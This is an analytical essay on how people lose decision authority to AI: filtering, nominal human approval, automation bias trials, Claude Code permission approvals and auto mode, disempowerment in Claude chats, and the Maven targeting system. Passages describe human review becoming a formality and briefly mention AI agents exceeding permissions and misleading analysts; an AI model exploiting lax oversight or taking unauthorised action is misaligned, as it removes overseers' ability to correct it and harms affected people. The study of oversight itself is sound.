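The experiment tested belief in AI prediction, not filtering, and both options stayed visible and unranked. A committee might react similarly to an application marked "predicted chance of success: 12%", even if the software forwarded every application. But that is a guess based on a task with two boxes and a few dollars. Predictions by human experts can also have this effect. In written scenarios about matters such as a job interview, people gave up the sure benefit in 37% of choices after a human expert's prediction, 27% after an AI prediction and 11% with no prediction.

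### Haven't staff and search engines always done this?

Every large organisation filters, so an objection to AI filtering on the ground that somebody is choosing the options would apply to secretaries too. The foundation's programme officer could set an application aside before the foundation bought software, and Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people. Human filters can also be unfair. Roy and colleagues cite studies that found discrimination in the screening of job applicants in the United States and India, while their own tests found no overall bias linked to names. Allouah and colleagues note that people, like machines, favour products near the top of a page.

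When many organisations use the same model to filter options, its errors can affect all of them at once. Suppose a village applies to five foundations for a new hall, and each foundation's officer has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good application. If the officers make their mistakes independently, all five will reject it about once in 100,000 cases. If the foundations all use the same model, and it wrongly rejects one good application in ten, all five could reject the village's application in one case out of ten. In practice, officers share some prejudices and foundations give their software different instructions, so the difference would be smaller, but still large enough to matter to the village.

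This argument also applies to search engines, which filter for millions of people at once, but they make it easier to see the other options. A search engine shows a list that obviously continues, and the user can turn to the next page or try other words. An AI assistant that answers with three hotels may give no sign of how many it considered. The user can ask for others, but the same system will choose those too. A committee is in a better position if it can open the folder of original applications without going through the software, so the foundation should keep that folder and make sure the members know where it is.

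Software can make filtering easier to see, if the organisation wants it to. A programme officer may not remember why she set a file aside months ago, but a program can record every file it received, the score it gave each one, the order it read them in and the model version in use. Few people will read these records, but an inquiry could use them.

The objection is right that AI filtering can improve on what came before. It is least convincing where one model serves a whole sector and nobody outside the system can reach the options it discarded. An organisation can tell whether its own software is an improvement only by checking which options the software discards and comparing them with those its staff used to discard.

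### Checking what the software threw away

An organisation can check a filter by reading a random sample of what it rejects. Suppose an employer's software rejects 9,000 of 10,000 applicants. The employer draws 150 of the rejected applications at random, mixes in 50 that passed, and removes the scores so that recruiters can't tell which are which. The recruiters who would normally make the decision then say which applicants they would have put forward.

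If recruiters would have chosen 2% of the discarded files, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one of them (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). Reading the sample takes five hours at two minutes a file. An employer that wants to catch rarer mistakes needs a larger sample.

| Share of discards that people would have chosen | Files to read for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
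| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

If the employer finds no wrongly rejected applicants in a sample of 150, their share among all rejected applicants is probably below 2%. That is reassuring, but 2% of 9,000 rejected applicants would still be 180 people. If the employer finds one, the share could be anywhere from about 0.02% to nearly 4%. The employer should then read a larger sample and look at why the software rejected that applicant. If the software fails to recognise a type of certificate, the same fault may explain hundreds of rejections.

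The employer should ask readers whether they would have given the applicant a place on the shortlist, not just whether the application was good, because an applicant can be good enough for the job and still rank below everyone shortlisted. Two people should read each application separately, since readers will disagree. When Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check the CVs in their study, average agreement was 81%, even though the researchers had planned how the CVs differed. The 50 applications that passed are a useful comparison, because a reader who rejects most of those too may simply be strict.

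A small organisation can read a larger share of what its software removes. If the foundation's software removes 180 applications and the members would have funded four of them, reading 95 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four. But five members could read all 180 by taking 36 each, and they probably should do this for one year.

The organisation can run a quicker test, without readers, by putting the same applications through the software again in a different order and comparing the two shortlists. If eight of the foundation's 20 places go to different projects, those eight places depended on the order of the files rather than their contents.

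Neither test will find an option that was never submitted. If an AI-written job advertisement asks for a degree that the work doesn't require, people without one may not apply, and no sample of rejected applications will include them. To learn about them, an employer would have to publish a second version without that requirement and see who else applies.

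## Testing whether human approval still decides the outcome

Reading a sample of rejected files shows what a filter has kept from people, but not what people do with the recommendations that reach them. An official may be free to reject any recommendation but never do so, either because the software is always right or because she has stopped checking them. In the second case her approval is nominal, meaning she would have signed a wrong recommendation too.

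### What a person needs in order to refuse

Suppose the benefits office's software recommends refusing a claim, and an official has to approve the refusal. To stop a mistake, she needs to see the payslips, not only the software's summary, and have time to read them. She needs to know the rules well enough to notice that the software has treated a one-off payment as monthly income. She must also be able to stop the refusal letter herself without damaging her career. If any of these is missing, the others may not help her much.

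*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes that organisations test for much the same conditions, and uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that weaken control while keeping its appearance. Some organisations may involve a person mainly to take the blame. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warns against this and adds that including a human doesn't by itself improve outcomes.

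A performance target can contain a hidden penalty for refusing. Suppose the official works 40 hours a week and must get through 1,000 recommendations in that time. Approving one takes two minutes, but rejecting one takes 20 because she has to write a justification. If she approves everything, she finishes with 400 minutes to spare. Each rejection takes 18 minutes longer than an approval, so she can reject at most 22 and still meet the target, however many mistakes the software makes.

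*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree. That would make approving as slow as rejecting. The office would also have to lower its target, since nobody can write 1,000 justifications in a week.

### Why the override rate misleads

The override rate is the share of AI recommendations that people reject or change. It is easy to collect, and a steady fall is worth investigating, but offices with the same rate can be very different. In each row of the next table, officials review 1,000 recommendations and override 20. The table assumes that overriding a wrong recommendation corrects it and that overriding a correct one creates a mistake.

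| Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones that officials override | Correct ones that officials override | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

The override rate is 2% in every row, but officials in the first office catch every error, those in the second catch 10%, and those in the third make things worse. The official with the weekly target could also have an override rate of about 2%, because she has no time to override more.

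*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a higher override rate isn't necessarily better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom made better pretrial release decisions than the algorithm advising them. These judges were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which did not predict misconduct particularly well. Counting how often each judge departed from the algorithm would not show which judges had good reasons.

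*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. The theory separates how well reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones from how readily they reject recommendations in general. Suppose 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer catches half of them while also rejecting 5% of the correct ones. Her manager tells her to be more suspicious but gives her no extra time or information. In the standard version of the theory, if she becomes suspicious enough to catch 16 errors instead of 10, she will also reject about 207 correct recommendations instead of 49. Her override rate almost quadruples, even though she is no better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

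### Tests that reveal more

An organisation can plant recommendations that it knows to be wrong and count how many its reviewers catch. Suppose the benefits office adds 40 of these to a month's work, and the officials catch 10, or 25%. If they also caught 20 real errors that month, the software probably made about 80 (20 ÷ 0.25), and 60 got through. This estimate is rough because, with only 40 planted cases, the true number of errors could easily be anywhere from 50 to 140 by chance alone. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, and somebody has to remove them before they affect a claimant.

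The office can also ask officials to record their own decision before they see the software's, and then check how often they switch when the two differ. The override rate alone doesn't show this. Suppose an official's first answer differs from the software's in 100 of 1,000 cases, and she switches to the software's answer in 95 of them. Her override rate is 0.5%, the same as if she had disagreed only five times and never switched. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of studies that treat agreement with an AI system as reliance on it.

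Recording a person's answer before they see the AI's advice takes time, so a busy office might do it only for a random sample of cases. Answering first need not remove the benefits of the advice. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

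The time people spend on each case can show that real review was impossible. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports that officers in active conflicts approved an AI system's targets in as little as twenty seconds. They used that time mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic of the target and did not examine how the system had classified the person. An average can hide such short reviews. If an official approves 90 claims in ten seconds each and spends two hours on each of ten others, her average is about 12 minutes. The median, ten seconds, describes what happens to most claimants much better. But a long review isn't necessarily a good one, because someone can spend 20 minutes on the wrong document.

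### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Researchers have tested doctors with planted errors, mostly in simulated cases. They were looking for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The tool was simulated and had an unusually high error rate, so these results can't be used to estimate how often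 wrong suggestions mislead radiologists in hospitals.

Newer trials have tested advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

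The doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7. That average includes the three cases in which both groups received good advice. If the errors didn't lower scores in those three, they lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Doctors could also choose whether to consult the chatbot, and only about 70% of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician.

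These doctors were allowed to ignore the advice, had been trained to question it, and had other sources to check it against. They had about 12 minutes for each case. The trial therefore suggests that an organisation can, on paper, meet most of the conditions for real approval and still have reviewers who let errors through. The trial was small, though, and the patients were fictitious.

People can also judge a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, trainee radiologists first put each scan in a risk category and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly despite a misleading AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A reviewer's notes may therefore show sound independent judgement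 even though the AI determined what happened to the patient.

Other studies found milder effects. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 for students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of court cases in which one side hadn't responded. The reviewers caught most of the incorrect recommendations but followed some, and the improvement from good advice outweighed the damage from bad advice.

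Better design can reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 doctors, ChatGPT's recommendations again contained serious errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how reliable the recommendation was likely to be. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But three other language models produced the traffic light, so part of the improvement came from relying on AI to judge when ChatGPT might be wrong. A mistake that all the models shared would probably have got a green light.

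### Professionals who reject good advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Good oversight requires people to avoid both. A hospital that worried only about over-reliance might train its doctors to ignore the software, and patients would then lose the benefit of its correct advice.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both errors by asking 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions before and after seeing an AI system's answer. In 171 cases, the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right. The physicians switched to the correct answer in 110 of these (64.3%) and failed to do so in the other 61. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. The physicians kept their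 correct answer in 31 of these (64.6%). With the AI's advice, their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The AI system also showed its sources, which should have helped the physicians check its answers. When they thought at least one source supported a correct answer, they adopted it 76.9% of the time, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, only 34.8% of those who had been right at first kept their own answer, compared with 92% when they saw no support. Physicians were therefore more willing to change their minds when they saw support, whether the AI was right or wrong. The study didn't assign the sources at random, so part of the difference may come from the questions themselves. A wrong answer that seems well supported is probably more tempting anyway.

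Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, also found signs of under-use. Doctors with access to GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well by itself. This is weaker evidence than the 61 missed corrections, because some doctors may have asked poor questions and never received good advice.

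### Approving what a coding agent does

Programmers who use AI agents approve far more actions than doctors or officials do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally stopped for approval before each action, but users could turn approval off and interrupt the agent if something seemed wrong.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. A turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

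Anthropic suggests that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit this, although they can't show how many mistakes these users missed. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. So the agent partly determines which decisions reach a person, and it may never ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise as doubtful. The data come from one company's products, and Claude itself did much of the classification.

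According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of these requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large choices than to hundreds of small ones.

Anthropic had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that people had approved. People stopped only six that it had let through, so adding a human reviewer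 to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by only about half a percentage point.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing a change to its product. The testers also had nothing to lose if a file was destroyed in the test environment, and people may be more careful with their own work. Even so, a catch rate of 5% late in a session is strong evidence that approval becomes a formality when requests are repeated. Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default for many users. This probably stops more dangerous commands, but software now decides which commands a person reviews.

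### Personal decisions in conversations with Claude

People can also hand decisions to AI in their private lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic.

On one definition, a person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask AI to write her comment to the planning authority, then submit a text that misstates her view. She hasn't lost the ability to write her own comment, but the one she submitted doesn't express her values.

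The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers studied anonymised summaries. In a validation test, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard, because a rating of "moderate" is within one level of every rating except "none".

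The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% about software development. Even a rate of 0.076% would mean 76,000 conversations a day if there were 100 million in total.

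In 0.018% of conversations, the researchers also found signs that people had acted against their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, people seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. The true figures are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude.

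Users' approval was a poor guide here too. In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when the potential for disempowerment was moderate or severe. Ratings were below average when people had visibly acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted a distorted belief. People who hold a false belief usually don't know it's false, so they have no reason to complain.

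Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't establish why. Claude, the people who rated it, or their willingness to discuss personal problems may have changed. The study covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating its rates as precise.

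### When a score is already the decision

European law has had to settle whether a person's signature is enough for a decision to count as human. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

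The word "solely" seemed to leave a gap, because a credit agency could say that it only calculated a score, while the bank could say that one of its employees had made the decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract (case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to refusal.

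The court considered what determines the outcome, rather than who has formal authority over it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would get an explanation from neither company, since the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated and the agency wouldn't have to. But the court didn't say how much influence counts as drawing "strongly" on a score. A regulator could test a score's influence by giving a bank's staff pairs of applications that differ only in the score. If the decision changes with the score in nearly every pair, whatever else is in the file, the staff are contributing very little to the decision.

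In February 2025, the court also held that a customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data in an automated credit check (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused her a contract worth €10 a month after the check, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria carried out. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing her how different data would have changed the result might help. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

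Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which makes a purely nominal approval harder to use as a defence. But it also allows more automated decisions than before, provided people can contest them and ask for human intervention. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 itself, so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

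### Does deferring to a better adviser give up authority?

A doctor who follows an excellent AI adviser because she has good reason to trust it may approve the same decisions as one who has stopped thinking. There is a serious case that the first doctor is exercising her authority, because choosing whom to trust is itself a decision, which people make whenever they hire a lawyer or follow a mountain guide. Sharma and colleagues also hold that deference isn't disempowering in itself; that depends on whether the person ends up with false beliefs or acts against her values.

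Deferring to software can also be the most accurate option. Suppose software answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 26% of cases, with the software right in 18% and the official right in 8%. If she always defers, 90% of the decisions will be correct. To improve on that, she has to settle more than 69% of the disagreements correctly (18 ÷ 26). An official who knows she can't do this has a good reason to defer, and overruling the software just to prove that she is in charge would harm claimants.

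The same numbers also show what she could lose. If she could always tell whether she or the software was right, 98% of the decisions would be correct. If an update lowered the software's accuracy to 70%, she would do better to trust herself. But if she no longer forms her own opinions, she won't notice that change, and after a few years she may no longer be right 80% of the time either.

Software can also be better at prediction without being a better judge of what to do. A credit score may accurately estimate that an applicant has a 10% chance of failing to repay, but whether a bank should accept that risk depends on how it weighs its losses against the applicant's need for a home.

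Both sides are partly right. As with the foundation's small grants, an official who can replace her AI adviser still lets it decide each case until she does. This can be sensible if she chose the adviser on good evidence, limited what it may decide, and regularly tests whether it still deserves her trust. If she does none of this, she hasn't made much of a choice, and her power to replace the adviser is unlikely to help her when its advice is wrong.

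It also matters whose decision the official is handing over. A patient may let a surgeon choose her treatment because the risk is hers to take. A benefits official who always follows the software takes the risk on behalf of claimants, who had no say in choosing the software and may reasonably expect the official to read their payslips.

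## Telling the three mechanisms apart in a mixed case

A benefits official who approves everything the software recommends may have lost her authority in any of three ways. Her office may have cut so many of her colleagues that she has no time to read the files, given the software's score the force of a veto, or let the software choose which files she sees. All three can happen at once. Her approvals would look the same to an observer in each case, so an investigator has to ask further questions to find out which mechanisms are at work.

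### Four questions

1. Must any person agree before the outcome takes effect? If nobody has to, and somebody once did, the answer points to human disenfranchisement. If somebody still has to, count the people who take part and compare the number with an earlier map of the same decision.
2. Can an AI output tip the result? Keep every person's vote fixed and change only the output. If the result changes, the answer points to AI enfranchisement. If it changes only when people follow the new output, the software is an adviser, and planted errors can show how closely they follow it.
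3. Who drew up the options, and could the deciders get the rest? If an AI system drew them up and the deciders can't reach the others, or never have time to, the answer points to agenda control.
4. Who can change the arrangement? The answer doesn't point to a particular mechanism. It shows whether the deciders can take back what they delegated, whether a few people elsewhere control the system, or whether the system can change its own role.

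The first question is usually the easiest to answer, because it is easy to check whether a payment needs a signature, while finding out what a filter removed can take days of reading. Stopping at the first clear answer is still a mistake, because a case can involve more than one mechanism. When the benefits office's software closes a routine claim, no person has to agree and the software's output settles the result, so the answers point to both human disenfranchisement and AI enfranchisement. Robodebt also left people out of the decision, but it followed a fixed rule, so no AI system gained a role in deciding.

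### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The US military's Maven Smart System is a harder case because people still approve the decisions and much of the evidence comes from the people who run or sell the system. Maven shows intelligence from many sources on one map and helps officers choose targets and strike them. It grew out of a project the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for objects. The data analysis company Palantir builds it, and American forces have used it in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

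According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research organisation CSIS, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war. The corps had about 20 staff, while the older cell had more than 2,000. The comparison comes from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, and doesn't show how many people chose or approved targets in Iran.

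Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a different comparison in an interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, while one person had now done the same work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By his figures, that person planned 1,300 to 2,600 times as many targets per week as each planner in 2003. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and Sankar's company sells the system. His figure of 50 to 100 people also conflicts with the 2,000 in the other comparison, unless the two describe different jobs, such as planning strikes in advance and reacting quickly to moving targets.

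Fewer people may work on each target, but far more people now use Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official, said the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But having an account doesn't give someone a say over a strike. The Marine Corps, for example, also uses a Maven application to file routine situation reports (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

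Maven recommends both what to strike and how. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can use it to list targets of a certain type, such as radar stations, and rank them by strategic importance. After an attack, Maven can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. CSIS adds that Maven can rank the forces available to carry out a given strike.

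Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop. Palantir also says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, tportal's *Pentagon prelomio* reports.

The number of targets a day depends on what one counts. In the next table, the strike totals are official, and the later pace is a CSIS estimate reported in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The last two rows come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, via GZERO Media (2026).

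| What the figure covers | Targets a day | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Official |
| Strikes in the first 96 hours | More than 500 on average | Official |
| Strikes in the first 38 days | About 340 on average | Official total of 13,000 |
| Strikes after the first three weeks | 300–500 | Outside estimate |
| Targets Maven could process without large language models | About 1,000 | Reported capacity |
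| Targets Maven could process with them | About 5,000 | Reported capacity, possibly from an unnamed official |

The figure of 5,000 is the weakest. CSIS notes that an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson of a fivefold increase in speed, which may be the source of the figure. The figure describes how many targets the system could handle in a day, and American forces have not reported striking nearly that many.

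Even the official totals don't measure what AI contributed. Manson told Tech Policy Press that the thousand strikes on the first day weren't necessarily because of AI. A military with enough aircraft and missiles can strike many targets that its staff chose weeks earlier. The totals also don't show whether the targets were the right ones. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate.

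### What the four questions reveal about Maven

If the official statements are correct, a person must agree to every strike, so people still take part in the decision, though fewer may be involved in each one. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson calls this wording vague and says it implies supervision rather than human decision-making. An officer who supervises a hundred strikes and could halt any of them might satisfy such a rule without choosing any of the targets.

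On the second question, Maven is an adviser, because nothing in the official accounts gives its output a vote or a veto. Its advice may still strongly influence decisions. Manson describes an army targeter who was sceptical at first but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. This suggests that the officer who makes the final decision may be relying on a check that hardly took place. The targeter was accepting possible targets at an early stage, though, so his experience doesn't show that anyone ordered strikes in the same way.

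The military's ambitions for speed make this a reasonable worry. The goal was for Maven to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. If a cell of 20 people divided those decisions equally, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough time for some simple tactical decisions, but usually not for checking who is inside a building.

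Agenda control has the strongest evidence. Software detects and ranks possible targets and proposes ways to strike them, and officers choose from the results. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. An officer who doubts what is on the screen may therefore have fewer other systems to check it against.

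However, people using the older systems also missed a lot. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone watching the footage. Maven may therefore show officers many possible targets they would once have missed. It can give them a longer list and still determine what is on it, so it could both improve their information and gain control over the agenda.

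In targeting, missing information can matter more than lacking the option to refuse a strike. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. US officials told the *New York Times* that an investigation had found the United States responsible. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a base, had become a school. He writes that the assessment also found that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the *Times* that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, so the role of AI remains disputed. Either way, an officer looking at the outdated map would have had the right to refuse the strike but no apparent reason to do so.

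The officer at the screen can't change the arrangement. People several levels higher still control it, and most of them never see an individual target. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a permanent programme with stable funding and to move its oversight to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. The army will manage future contracts with Palantir, and Congress approves the money.

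On this evidence, agenda control is the best-supported diagnosis. Fewer people probably take part in each decision, but the only firm evidence for this comes from exercises, and there is no public evidence of formal AI membership. Debating only whether a human approves each strike would miss most of this. Outsiders could judge better if the military published how many proposed targets its officers rejected and how often they struck something Maven had not proposed.

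### The mechanisms side by side

| Mechanism | What changes | What stays the same | Sign to look for | Typical misdiagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human disenfranchisement | Fewer people take part, or fewer cases reach them | Often the voting rule, and sometimes every job | More cases close with no person involved | Assuming that people still decide because nobody has lost a job |
| AI enfranchisement | An AI output counts towards the result | People may keep their seats, votes and cases | The result changes with the output while every person's vote stays fixed | Judging by title, and so overlooking a minimum score that works as a veto |
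| Agenda control | An AI system determines which options reach people, or in what order | Every seat, vote and coalition | People would have chosen some of the options they never saw | Concluding that people are in charge because they choose freely from the list |

Telling the mechanisms apart matters because a remedy for one may do nothing about another. A rule that an officer must approve every strike keeps a person in the decision, but it doesn't give the officer any more information. If a foundation removes the software's vote but keeps using its shortlist, the same projects may still win.

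### How one mechanism leads to another

Suppose a city has 2,000 restaurants and ten food inspectors. Each week the inspectors choose 100 restaurants to visit, based on complaints and their memory of which kitchens were dirty last time. To save money, the city cuts the team to four, who can make only 40 visits a week. They no longer have time to read the complaints, so software reads them, gives each restaurant a risk score and lists 60 for the inspectors to choose from. Cutting the team (human disenfranchisement) has led to software narrowing the inspectors' options (agenda control).

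The inspectors can still visit restaurants that aren't on the list, but they rarely do. A manager notices this and makes the booking system refuse visits to any restaurant that scores below 50. This probably looks like a small administrative change, since it blocks visits that hardly anyone was making. But now the inspectors can't visit a restaurant that scores 40, even if all four agree to. The score has become a veto, so agenda control has led to AI enfranchisement.

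The veto then makes the software look better than it is. Because nobody visits low-scoring restaurants, nobody finds the dirty kitchens among them, and the records contain no evidence that the scores are wrong. The city may take this as proof that the software works and decide that it needs only three inspectors. If it later hires six more, they still can't visit the restaurant that scored 40 until someone changes the booking system.

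The city could have stopped this at any point. If it had kept all ten inspectors, they could have used the hours of reading the software saved them to visit restaurants the list left out. Maven's users face a similar choice. Twenty people can't look through everything that 2,000 once did, so they have to rely on the software's selection. If the military kept more analysts, some could look for targets and facts that the software had missed.

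### Authority that passes to the people who control the AI

When people who use AI software lose authority, it may go to other people rather than to the software. If a general decides that Maven should rank missile batteries above radar stations, authority moves from the analysts who used to weigh each site to the general, who can set the order of thousands of sites at once. An investigator can check for this by finding out whose instructions would change the output and whether those people know what they are choosing.

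The dispute over Maven's language model is largely about which people may set limits on its use. Anthropic's Claude has provided Maven's language abilities. According to CSIS, the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "any lawful use" of Claude, and Anthropic refused to give up terms that restricted its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. Whichever side wins, the authority over those limits would not belong to Claude.

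### Persuasion and unauthorised action

Persuasion changes what people want or believe, while their votes and options stay the same. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe, falsely, that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. In this account, the AI system had no vote, and the military could still leave the ship alone.

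A ranked list can persuade people and control their agenda at the same time. An employer could separate the two effects by asking some recruiters to read every application on the list. If they still prefer the application the software ranked first, and would not have preferred it without the ranking, the software is persuading them. If they now choose differently, the main problem was that they used to stop reading halfway down the list.

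An AI agent that exceeds its permissions takes power nobody granted it, whereas the three mechanisms usually work through roles and permissions that people have given.

### Losing authority and losing control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. One way to lose control is to become unable to set or change goals. For example, a group may be unable to come together to choose a goal, or may keep pursuing one that no longer makes sense. Control in this sense is broader than decisive authority, which concerns who settles a particular outcome.

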